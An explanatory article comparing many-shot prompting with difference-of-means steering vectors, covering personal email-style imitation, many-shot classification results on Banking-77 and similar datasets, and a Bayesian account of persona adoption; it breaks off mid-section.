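# Many-Shot Prompting as the Baseline for Behavior Defined by Examples

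## Defining a behavior by examples: the prompt, the vector and the comparison

Many-shot prompting controls a language model by placing dozens or hundreds of examples of a behavior in the model's input. It requires no training, and it also requires no description of the behavior, which helps when a behavior is easier to show than to describe.

One person's email style is such a target. Suppose an office manager has a folder of two hundred sent emails and wants a model to draft new ones that sound like her. She could describe her style as brief and friendly, with few exclamation marks, but thousands of people write emails that fit that description and sound nothing like hers. The emails in the folder show her style even if nobody can describe it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto et al., 2025), which tested how well models imitate ordinary people's writing, also argues that personal style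 is subtle and implicit, and that settings for tone or formality capture little of it.

She can paste the emails from the folder into the prompt, or she can use them to make a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal state while it writes. To make the vector, she runs the model over the emails, records its internal numbers and condenses them.

### The emails as a prompt

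A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its output one token at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. If each email with its subject line takes 400 tokens (a guess), the manager's whole folder takes 80,000, less than a tenth of the input limit.

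Each email in the prompt is an exemplar, which is an example of the target behavior. Here, an exemplar is a subject line followed by the message she wrote. The number of exemplars is the shot count, N. A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has about ten or fewer, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. A new subject line follows the last exemplar, and the model continues the pattern.

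In-context learning is the change in behavior that the exemplars cause. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, so the change disappears when the exemplars are removed from the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, contrast it with in-weights learning, where training changes the weights. They use the term "many-shot" only for cases where performance keeps improving as the number of examples reaches the dozens or hundreds. Only a test can show whether a given behavior is one of those cases.

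### The emails as a vector

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its activation, which passes through a stack of layers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h̃ = h + attention(h and the activations of all earlier tokens)

h(next layer) = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

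Exemplars influence the model through attention. Each token of the new email draws on the activations of the two hundred old emails, which the model can keep in a key-value cache instead of processing the emails again. A steering vector changes activations directly. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one token's activation can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. Their proof covers a single layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, and the match becomes harder to preserve as more prompt tokens are added. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a vector could replace 80,000 tokens of email, though it is encouraging for a one-word prompt.

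The simplest steering vector is the difference-of-means vector. Someone runs the model on examples of the target behavior, records the activations at one layer and averages them, then does the same for a contrasting set and subtracts:

v = mean activation on target examples − mean activation on contrasting examples

For the manager, a sensible contrasting set would be generic emails under the same subject lines, which a model can write. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, build a vector for each user in this way, a style vector. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) also subtracts generic text from the user's own, *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* giving as the reason that the shared content cancels and the style remains. While the model writes, the software then changes the activation h at the chosen layer:

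h′ = h + m·v

Here m is the steering strength (some papers write λ or α). Papers also differ on where they add the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it at the last token position. Zhang and colleagues add it at every token the model generates, and Zhu and Zhu add it over a short span that starts with the last token of the prompt. In each case the later layers compute from h′ instead of h, so the next-token probabilities shift. The sampled tokens then become context for the rest of the email and can carry the effect further.

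Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number rises with the manager's clipped manner and the second with talk of invoices. Three of her emails give (4, 1), (6, 3) and (5, 5), with a mean of (5, 3). Generic emails under the same three subject lines give (1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4), with a mean of (2, 3). The difference between the means is v = (5, 3) − (2, 3) = (3, 0). The second number cancels because invoices come up equally in both sets.

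Now the model is about to write the opening of a new email, and its activation is (2, 1). Suppose the remaining layers simply set the log-odds of a clipped opening ("Quick one:") over a stock opening ("I hope this email finds you well") to the first number minus 3.

| Steering strength m | Activation h′ | Chance of the clipped opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 27% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1) | 62% |
| 1 | (5, 1) | 88% |
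| 3 | (11, 1) | over 99.9% |

The bottom row would probably be a failure in a real model, although it looks like a success here. None of her emails produced a first number above 6, and the later layers never learned to handle an 11. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering stopped working predictably once m grew too large, and Zhang and colleagues found that steering too strongly disrupted the generated text.

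A poor contrasting set causes a different problem, because the vector then includes the difference in topic. If the generic emails had been about office parties, with a mean of (2, 1), the vector would have been (3, 2), and every steered email would have drifted toward invoices.

Where in the text the activations are recorded also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the source text and token positions. A response counted as a success if it was readable and showed the target behavior. Activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behavior, before any answer, gave an average success rate of 0.476 across three models. Activations from finished answers alone gave 0.216 at the last token and 0.198 averaged over all tokens. Their explanation is that the useful signal lies more where the model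 is about to produce the behavior than where the behavior has already appeared. This is a problem for the manager, because sent emails are finished text and she has no good instruction to put before them. But she could record the activation after a few complete emails and the opening words of another. Ye and colleagues also tested this construction, with three demonstrations.

### What "unoptimized" excludes

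An unoptimized prompt contains exemplars drawn at random and used as they are. It involves no search over rewritten versions of the prompt, no soft prompt (a set of learned input vectors that need not correspond to real words), and no selection of new exemplars for each query.

Here, a steering vector defined by examples is one computed without gradient training. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling models, includes a trained variant, in which the vector is adjusted to maximize the probability of the target responses. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes trained vectors as more effective than optimization-free ones, which include the difference-of-means vector.

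Choosing exemplars to match each query can make style imitation worse. Wang and colleagues scored imitations with an authorship-verification model, a classifier that judges whether two texts share an author. The imitations scored 95.44% when the prompt included five of the writer's emails chosen at random, but 81.28% when the five were on the same topic as the email to be written. They suspect that emails on a narrow topic have too little stylistic variety for the imitating model to pick up.

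The difference-of-means vector is only partly "unoptimized". It involves no gradient training, but someone still has to choose the layer and the strength. Bao and colleagues note that the usual search over strengths requires sampling hundreds of steered responses for each vector. A randomly drawn prompt has no equivalent setting to tune except N, so the vector has a small advantage in the comparison, which matters when the scores are close.

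Raw examples are the baseline because anyone who has them can paste them into a prompt in a minute. Optimizing a prompt or vector from the same examples takes more work, and is worth doing only if the result is better. If the tuned prompt or vector scores lower than the pasted examples, the optimization has lost something that was in the data.

The main objection to the many-shot baseline is cost. Tan and colleagues point out that steering adds no tokens to the prompt, which makes each request cheaper and removes the limit of the context window. A vector that performs slightly worse than the prompt could still be the right choice for a company that drafts a million emails a day, but the company can't judge whether the saving is worth it without knowing how much worse the vector performs. A good optimized method may well beat raw exemplars too, so they are not an upper limit on performance.

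### The matched comparison

A matched comparison uses the same exemplars for the prompt and the vector, and scores both on the same model and the same test items. The manager would write a 200-shot prompt, build a vector from the same 200 emails, and have one model draft replies to the same fifty new subject lines with each. One difference remains, because the vector also needs contrasting emails. If a model writes them, she at least doesn't have to supply more data.

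Published comparisons seldom take this form. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) rightly uses the same contrastive pairs for every baseline, but those baselines are other steering methods. AxBench compares prompting with steering, and prompting beat every other method when the benchmark appeared. However, its targets start as written descriptions, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another model generates the training examples from them.

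Later results are mixed. The steering method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares favorably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting stays ahead on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting is still the strongest method on AxBench, but a new steering method beats it on three other tests. The paper's explanation for prompting's lead is that explicit instructions suit topical control especially well. The manager cannot write an explicit instruction, so these results provide little evidence about her folder.

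### Three questions of fidelity

The question "Does it sound like her?" covers three things that need separate measurements: whether the draft shows the target behavior at all, whether it matches the examples in detail, and what else changed.

AxBench handles part of this well. A judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the final score zero. A vector that forces the target into every sentence and ruins the grammar therefore scores zero. However, the score doesn't measure how well a response captures the target's details. This hardly matters when the target is a bridge, but a personal style consists mostly of such details.

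Different measures of the same text can give very different results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's imitation emails, written with five exemplars, scored 96.15% on authorship verification, but GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, classified only 16.86% of them as human. Wang and colleagues caution that the detector may be tuned to GPT models in particular. A style score can also reflect topic. When Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote emails from content summaries, with no exemplars, another classifier ranked the right person in its top five out of 150 candidates for 28.93% of the emails, compared with about 3% for guessing. The researchers attribute most of this effect to overlap in topic.

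The two methods have different side effects. A prompt full of old emails can leak a client's name or an old invoice total into the new draft. A vector doesn't contain that text, but it can make the model less fluent or cause it to stray from the request. Bao and colleagues list ignored instructions as one of the two common failures of steering.

### The recovery ratio

Recovery expresses how much of the many-shot prompt's gain over zero-shot a vector also achieves:

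recovery = (vector score − zero-shot score) / (many-shot score − zero-shot score)

Suppose a judge scores the manager's drafts out of 100. Zero-shot drafts get 40, drafts from the 200-shot prompt get 80, and steered drafts get 70. Recovery is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the vector didn't improve the score, a value above 1 means it did better than the exemplars, and a negative value normally means it lowered the score. Recovery reflects only what the judge scores. A vector could reach 0.75 on style while fluency collapses, so each aspect of fidelity needs its own ratio.

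Recovery is unstable when its denominator, the gain from prompting, is small. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's verification score on news articles rose only from 93.14 with no exemplars to 95.28 with five. If a vector's gain were divided by that gain, one extra point on the vector's score would raise recovery by 0.47. On emails, where GPT-4o's score rose from 85.02 to 96.15, one extra point would raise it by 0.09.

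Using a few-shot prompt in the denominator can inflate the vector's result. If five emails had brought the manager's drafts to 60, the same vector score of 70 would give (70 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 1.5, and a vector that captures three quarters of what the full folder offers would appear to beat prompting. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they built style vectors from each user's whole history and tested them against prompts that held two retrieved texts. For paraphrased tweets, word overlap with the user's real text was 0.2506 without personalization, 0.2571 with the two texts and 0.2827 with the vector, which gives a "recovery" of 4.9. For abstracts of papers, the two texts lowered the score from 0.2056 to 0.2035 while the vector raised it to 0.2060, so the formula gives −0.19 even though the vector helped slightly. Neither number estimates how the vector would compare with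 a prompt that held the whole history.

Scoring the conditions on different test items can distort the ratio just as badly, and the distortion is harder to spot. Suppose the steered drafts scored 70 on a set of easy subject lines where zero-shot drafts would have scored 60 and many-shot drafts 90. The vector's true recovery on that set is 10/30, or 0.33. Combining that 70 with the zero-shot 40 and many-shot 80 from the harder set would give 0.75.

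## Sorting questions into categories with up to 2,000 examples

The recovery ratio compares a steering vector's gain with the gain from a many-shot prompt. Researchers have measured the prompt's gain most thoroughly for classification, in which a model reads a short text and picks one label from a fixed list. Each label is right or wrong, so a program can grade thousands of answers. The classification studies built no steering vectors, so they provide only the prompt's gain for a matched comparison.

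*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that later work builds on. The experiment used five classification datasets and one summarization dataset. In Banking-77, one of the classification datasets, the model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 intents. For example, "My physical card is not working" belongs under "card not working". The models tested were open and had about 7 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and three versions of Llama 2 with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens.

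For each dataset, they shuffled the training examples ten times, took the first N from each shuffle as the prompt, and averaged the accuracy on 250 test questions. Every question got the same examples, so this is strictly an unoptimized prompt. They also restricted the output to valid labels, so a model couldn't invent one.

### How far accuracy rises

Going from 10 to 1,000 exemplars raised the accuracy of Llama2-80k, the version with the longest window, by 36.8 points on average across the five datasets. The largest gain in the study was 50.8 points. Where the rise flattens out depends on the dataset. Bertsch and colleagues define the saturation point as the smallest N they tested at which accuracy reaches 95% of the model's maximum. For Llama2-80k they found:

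| Dataset | Labels | Most exemplars in the prompt | Saturation point | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 2,000 | 75 | 90.0% |
| TREC-fine (the same questions, finer types) | 50 | 2,000 | 500 | 77.2% |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 2,000 | 500 | 87.5% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 1,750 | 750 | 88.1% |
| Clinic-150 (requests in ten domains) | 151 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 89.3% |

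Part of the gain comes from covering more labels. If the 77 banking labels were equally common, a random prompt of N exemplars would miss any given label with probability (76/77)^N, which is 88% at N = 10, 27% at N = 100 and about 0.1% at N = 500. With ten exemplars, then, the prompt usually contains no example of the right label, and the model has to guess which permitted label fits. With 500, the prompt almost always contains one, yet Llama2-80k needed 750 exemplars to saturate, so further examples of labels it had already seen were still helping.

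Bertsch and colleagues tested whether the number of labels affects the saturation point by removing half the labels at random. The saturation point fell from 50% to 23% of Llama2-80k's window on Clinic-150, and from 43% to 29% on Banking-77. On TREC-fine it rose from 25% to 32%, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain where saturation occurs. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, found a similar pattern with prompts of up to 128 exemplars. Yes-or-no classification levelled off at around 16 to 32 exemplars, while classification into many categories showed no clear saturation point.

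### Choosing, ordering and grouping the exemplars

A common alternative to random exemplars is retrieval, which picks the exemplars most similar to each question. Bertsch and colleagues used BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. On Banking-77, where retrieval helped most, its advantage over random exemplars fell from 51.5 points with one exemplar to 4.9 points with 1,500. This makes sense because a large random set already contains many of the exemplars retrieval would pick.

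Retrieval was still more accurate, with far fewer exemplars. The original Llama 2, which has room for only about 100 banking exemplars, reached 93.2% with retrieved ones. Llama2-80k has room for 1,750 but peaked at 88.1% with random ones. Retrieval did better partly because it could draw on the whole training set of 10,003. So retrieval can beat a baseline of raw exemplars when the task is to find the right label. For personal email, though, Wang and colleagues got worse imitations from emails on the same topic than from random ones.

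Order mattered less as prompts grew. When Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the same exemplars, the share of answers that changed was less than half as large at 1,000 exemplars as at 10. Grouping the exemplars by label, however, lowered the 32,000-token Llama 2's score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points at 1,169 exemplars. It made little difference in small prompts, where few labels appear more than once. The office manager therefore has a reason to shuffle her folder before pasting it, although the penalty may not carry over to emails sorted by client rather than by label.

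### Look-up at the moment of answering

There are at least two ways in which a thousand exemplars could help. The model might combine them while reading, so that by the end of the prompt it has worked out a general rule for each label. Or it might store them more or less separately and look up the relevant ones when the question arrives. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by cutting connections between exemplars. One version of the test, with Llama2-80k and 500 banking exemplars, went as follows:

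1. They divided the prompt into ten blocks of 50 exemplars.
2. They changed the attention mask, which determines the earlier tokens that each token can draw on. An exemplar could now draw only on its own block and on whichever other blocks the test allowed.
3. They left the test question free to draw on all 500 exemplars.
4. They measured accuracy and compared it with normal attention. The weights and the exemplars stayed the same throughout.

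| What an exemplar could draw on, besides its own block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything before it (normal attention) | 80.0% |
| Nothing | 18.7% |
| The previous block | 51.2% |
| The first block of the prompt | 62.2% |
| The first block and the previous block | 75.1% |
| The first block and the two previous blocks | 77.5% |

The first block matters so much because it is an attention sink. Language models put a large part of their attention on the opening tokens of any text, and they work badly when a mask hides those tokens.

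They then varied the block size and the number of blocks separately, using the last pattern in the table and the 32,000-token Llama 2. With the exemplars fixed, blocks of 50 gave 95% of normal performance on Banking-77, and blocks of fewer than ten gave almost none. With the block size fixed at ten or more, adding blocks raised accuracy steeply, even though each exemplar still drew on the same small neighborhood. They infer that longer prompts help mainly by providing more exemplars to look up, not by allowing a better rule to be worked out across all of them.

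The models can look up a label that is in the prompt. In another test, Bertsch and colleagues put the test questions into the prompt with their labels. With 250 exemplars, the two long-context versions of Llama 2 gave the right label about 98% of the time.

The block test is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. First, the "neighborhood" is large. With blocks of 50, an exemplar near the end of the prompt can draw directly on up to 199 others, which is 40% of a 500-exemplar prompt. Second, information can travel indirectly. In the first layer, a block draws on the two blocks before it. By the next layer, those blocks already carry information from the two before them, so a model with dozens of layers could pass information along the whole prompt.

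*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, partly answers both objections. With prompts of 90,000 tokens, the same pattern removed over 90% of the attention connections and the model still performed well, so the size of the neighborhood is not the whole explanation. But when each block could attend only to itself and the first block, not to its neighbors, accuracy on Banking-77 with 800 exemplars fell from 81% to 34%. It fell to 2% when the first block was hidden too. The model therefore needs to read each exemplar alongside some others. Provided it does, look-up remains the best explanation of why the thousandth exemplar helps. If that explanation is right, replacing the prompt with one fixed vector may not work well, because a vector that is the same for every question gives the model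 nothing to look up.

### Training on the same exemplars

A developer with a thousand labeled examples could also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training. Bertsch and colleagues tried full fine-tuning of Llama 2 and LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the long prompt, even with additional examples. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best result, but only with far more examples than fit in the window. On Clinic-150, neither method beat the prompt with the same number of examples. If anything, these results overstate how well fine-tuning works, because the researchers kept whichever version of the trained model scored highest on the test questions.

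Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt with 2,400 random banking examples scored 91%, while LoRA trained on the same 2,400 scored 81%. LoRA also scored 91% when trained on the full training set, which is four times as large.

The advantage over training holds only for this kind of training. *RuleChef* (2026), a paper on generating classification rules, cites older results in which small models built for sentence matching reached 86 to 87% on Banking-77 after training on ten examples per label, or 770 in all. That is close to Llama2-80k's accuracy with more than twice as many examples. *DeepOpen* (2026) reports 94.1% on Banking-77, the current reference point for a trained classifier. Someone who only needs to sort bank messages should probably train a classifier. The office manager doesn't have quite the same option, because her task is to produce text.

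### A later study with a plateau

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results, also on Banking-77, for instruction-tuned Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters given up to 70 exemplars per label. The 8B model's reported accuracy levelled off at about 50 to 70 exemplars per label (3,850 to 5,390 in total) and varied by 2 to 3% with the order of the exemplars. The 70B model's accuracy fell at 5,390.

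They say that the largest prompt, with 5,390 exemplars, fills the models' 128,000-token window, which is about 24 tokens per exemplar. Bertsch and colleagues counted an average of 27.4 with Llama 2, and at that rate the prompt would need roughly 148,000 tokens, too many to fit. Llama 3 models have a larger vocabulary and split the same text into fewer tokens, so 24 is possible. However, Xiao and colleagues fitted only 2,400 exemplars into 90,000 tokens, and at that rate even 3,850 would overflow the window. Prompt formats differ between the studies, but the largest prompt was at the very limit of the models' window.

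There is little evidence for the plateau. The 8B model's score rose from 80.8% at 50 exemplars per label to 82.3% at 70, a smaller change than the variation between orderings. Upasani and colleagues list no prompt sizes between 5 and 50 exemplars per label, and nothing larger than 70 fits. If the 8B model behaved like Llama2-80k, which saturated at about ten per label, its score leveled off somewhere between 5 and 50.

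The two studies mostly agree about small models with random exemplars, since neither found that adding more did real damage. Upasani and colleagues did find damage with the 70B model and with exemplars selected for similarity. When they used the most similar exemplars within each label, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 83.4% with one exemplar per label to 67.4% with 70.

They explain the decline by redundancy and by competition for attention, but a simple calculation suggests that competition alone can't be the reason. Suppose each exemplar with the right label gets 100 times the attention of any other. The share of attention that goes to right-label exemplars is then

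100r / (100r + N − r)

where r is their number. In a balanced prompt r is always N/77, so the share is 57% at 77 exemplars and still 57% at 5,390.

Grouping exemplars by label may be a better explanation. A random draw of 5,390 exemplars contains about 70 per label, so its contents are nearly the same as those of a prompt with exactly 70 per label. Yet the random draw scored 82.3% and the label-by-label selection 67.4%. If the selected exemplars stood in the prompt one label after another, they were in the arrangement that lowered the score by 25.7 points in the earlier study. In a related result, Xiao and colleagues found that clustering similar exemplars into the same attention block lowered accuracy on Banking-77 from 82.0% to 69.6%. Nobody has tested this explanation on the prompts of Upasani and colleagues.

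Other differences make harm harder to see in the work of Bertsch and colleagues. Their main experiments stopped at 2,000 exemplars, while the 70B model's drop came at 5,390. They also forced valid labels in those experiments, which hides any tendency of a very long prompt to produce malformed answers; Upasani and colleagues mention no such restriction. These choices can affect results greatly. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning scored 35.9% with 5,390 exemplars in the tests by Upasani and colleagues, and 91% with 2,400 in those by Xiao and colleagues, who also forced valid labels. Accuracy did sometimes fall in the experiments by Bertsch and colleagues. At the maximum N, it was up to 2.3 points below a model's best with random exemplars and up to 5.2 points below with retrieved exemplars. A test of 250 questions has a standard error of about two points at these accuracies, so most of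 the declines could be noise.

Upasani and colleagues also tested the 70B model on other tasks, with up to 32 exemplars. On SWDE, which involves extracting facts from web pages, the score rose from 74.2% with no exemplars to 92.9% with four and 96.4% with 32. English-to-German translation was scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. That score rose from 34.5 with no exemplars to 37.0 with four and 37.5 with 32. The model could already translate, so it had little to learn from the exemplars. This small gain is a poor guide to imitating a stranger's emails, which is also open-ended writing, because the model has no prior knowledge of the stranger.

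### Exemplars that show their reasoning

A banking exemplar consists of a message and a label. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 mathematics exemplars, each containing a question, a worked solution and an answer. One geometry exemplar can take about 30 times as many tokens as a banking exemplar.

As exemplars were added, models that answer directly gave unstable results and often got worse, including the 70B version of Llama 3.3. Models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer mostly improved on mathematics. One of these, Qwen3-14B, scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 exemplars, 65.1% with 64, and 73.1% with 128, so a test that stopped at 64 would have missed the gain. On DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, the same model fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

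On Banking-77, a labeling task, the exemplars most similar to the question worked better than the least similar ones. On the reasoning tasks, the most similar exemplars did worse than the least similar or unselected ones. Chung and colleagues explain that two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar exemplar may lead the model to the wrong solution.

They argue that reasoning models learn a procedure from the exemplars. To test this, they kept every question and answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first exemplar.

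| Model, geometry | Working | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Corrupted | 67.0% | 70.6% |

Chung and colleagues stress that corruption lowered the scores at 128 exemplars, but scores with corrupted prompts still rose a lot between 16 and 128. The 8B model kept 8.1 points of its 9.4-point gain, and the 14B model kept about half of its gain. Most of the smaller model's gain from the extra exemplars evidently didn't depend on each problem having the right working.

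The effect of order also differed from the effect seen with labels. In their main experiment, the spread between random orderings grew rather than shrank as they added worked exemplars. The pattern was less regular when they repeated the test on new exemplars. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points at 16 exemplars to 1.6 at 90, but for Qwen3-14B on number theory it was 0.9 at 16 and 0.8 at 128.

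Chung and colleagues also found that models often did better with worked solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's own, even when the self-written ones reached wrong answers. With 16 geometry examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.6% using the dataset's solutions and 35.6% using its own incorrect ones. The researchers think that a model makes better use of text that resembles its own output. This effect can't help the manager, whose emails are useful because they don't read like the model's output.

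### Newer models

It is hard to say how much of this applies to current models. Bertsch and colleagues tested two of the strongest models of their time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 exemplars. Accuracy improved beyond the usual few-shot range but levelled off early. Part of the improvement came from learning which labels exist, since the models kept giving fewer invalid answers after accuracy had stopped rising.

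GPT-5.2 is the newest model with a published many-shot curve in this line of work. Chung and colleagues tested it with worked examples and found that going from 16 to 128 examples barely changed its geometry score (76.0% to 75.8%) but raised its DetectiveQA score from 80.5% to 85.7%. Optimizing the order of the examples helped geometry more than adding examples did, raising the score from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 examples.

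Models released in 2026 appear mostly in few-shot tests. In *QCalEval* (2026), a benchmark of plots from quantum-computing experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 with no exemplars and 84.7 with five. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with a single exemplar and got worse with more, so whether more exemplars help or hurt can depend on the model family. The benchmark uses images and very short prompts, so these results don't show what 500 text exemplars would do.

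Banking-77 may also have become too easy to show how much exemplars help. In *RuleChef*, Kimi-K2, an open model from 2025, scored over 98% on 200 banking messages from 25 of the 77 categories when the researchers simply prompted it. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but a model that already scores this high has little to gain from exemplars. The label names also reveal much of the answer. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a study of long-context attention, avoids this by replacing the names with numbers, so a model can learn what each number means only from the exemplars. This design is better for measuring what a model learns from exemplars, and it is closer to the manager's problem, since no label in her prompt describes how she writes.

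### What label accuracy misses about style and character

Each banking example shows the model only one of 77 labels, so the model needs hundreds of examples to see the whole task. But a single email shows many features of its writer's style. We therefore can't use the points where labeling performance levels off to predict whether style needs more examples or fewer. The model might pick up a writer's greeting after five emails but need a hundred to learn how she refuses requests, because she seldom refuses one.

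Looking up similar examples also helps less with writing than with classification. A model can classify a new banking question by copying the label of a similar old one. But no old email contains the reply to a new subject line, so to write a good draft the model has to imitate her style without copying the content of her old emails.

Imitating a character requires consistency across subjects. Someone who imitates a cautious person has to be cautious about money, travel and medicine, including in situations that no example covers. A model can label 88% of banking messages correctly by handling each one separately, and the score doesn't reward consistency between answers. Persona tests measure consistency more directly, and accuracy on them follows an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows.

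SAMSum, a summarization dataset, is the only test by Bertsch and colleagues in which the models wrote sentences. Scores improved up to at least 250 examples, and choosing examples by retrieval sometimes did worse than choosing them at random. But BERTScore, the measure used, compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference, so a summary could score well even if it sounded nothing like the reference's writer. The best scores of all five models were between 79.8 and 82.0.

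## Adopting a persona from up to 128 answered questions

A persona is a pattern of behavior, such as flattery or ruthlessness, that stays the same across subjects. Bigelow and colleagues measured how a model adopts a persona as the number of answered questions in its prompt rises from 0 to 128, while also steering it with a vector.

### Questions with a known answer

Each exemplar contains a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the persona's answer. For example, a psychopathic persona answers Yes to "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The five main personas expressed psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions, and the persona answered Yes to half of them, so a model couldn't score well by always answering Yes. The exemplars appeared in the prompt as earlier chat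 turns, as if the model had already given those answers.

Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviors that a model can produce but rarely shows by default. They also expected both methods to help a lot, and the prompt to reach nearly 100% within 128 exemplars. Their study can therefore show what adoption looks like but not how common it is.

For each persona, they built a difference-of-means vector from activations at the last token. The target examples were questions with the persona's answer attached, and they made the contrasting set just by swapping Yes and No. (The office manager can't create contrasting emails this easily.) They then tried every second layer and kept the one where steering worked best, which was layer 12 in their main model, Llama-3.1-8B.

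In the main experiment, the researchers tested every combination of 25 prompt sizes and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, where a negative strength pushes away from the persona. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random test question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They fitted their formula to 29 of the strengths, the same number they tested between −3 and 3.

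This comparison is not quite matched. The vector and the prompts drew on the same dataset, but Bigelow and colleagues don't state whether both used the same questions, and the vector stayed the same however many exemplars the prompt held. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the two methods combine than of which one makes better use of a given set of examples.

### Exemplars as evidence, steering as a prior

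The formula starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Let c be the persona, c′ any other way of answering, and x the exemplars in the prompt. In terms of odds, the rule is

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the odds of the persona after the exemplars. The first bracket is the prior odds, before the exemplars. The second bracket is the evidence, meaning how much better the persona accounts for the exemplars than the alternative does. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of the persona after the exemplars equal the log prior odds plus the log of the evidence.

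The log prior odds are a constant, b. For a persona the model rarely shows, b is well below zero. A value of −6 means odds of about 1 to 400.

The evidence grows with N. Every exemplar's answer fits the persona, so the persona pays no penalty, while the alternative pays the same penalty for each answer it gets wrong. On that reasoning alone, the log evidence would be proportional to N, and the hundredth exemplar would count as much as the first. Language models don't behave that way. Earlier studies of long prompts found that the extra surprise at the nth exemplar shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Summing this from the first exemplar to the Nth gives approximately

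A·N^(1−α) / (1−α) = γN^(1−α)

with γ standing for A/(1−α). If α is 0, all exemplars count equally. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many exemplars. Bayes' rule doesn't supply this discount. An ideal reasoner who treated the exemplars as independent would count each one in full, so α is a description of how models behave that Bigelow and colleagues added to the theory.

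The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If that is right, the log-odds of the persona can be written as w·h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w is a list of weights that picks out the persona's direction. Steering replaces h with h + m·v, and

w·(h + m·v) = w·h + m(w·v)

The added amount is a·m, where a = w·v. It doesn't depend on h, so it is the same whatever the prompt contains. In the two-number example with the clipped emails, the log-odds were the first number minus 3 and the vector was (3, 0), so a = 3.

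A push that ignores the prompt acts like a change in what the model believed before reading it. That is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a shifted prior. Putting the pieces together gives the formula they fitted:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

(An earlier line in the derivation has some of the signs reversed.) The words "prior" and "evidence" are an interpretation; the experiment can test only whether the two contributions are additive. In this formula, a vector that adds 4 to the log-odds has the same effect as a batch of exemplars that adds 4.

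The S-shaped curve comes from converting log-odds L into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Increasing L from −6 to −5 raises the probability only from 0.25% to 0.67%, but increasing L from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73%. So as the evidence builds up smoothly, the behavior can barely change at first, then change quickly, then level off near 100%. Someone who tested only the first ten exemplars might wrongly conclude that exemplars don't work for this persona.

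### How many exemplars a vector replaces

With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds simplify to a·m − 6 + √N.

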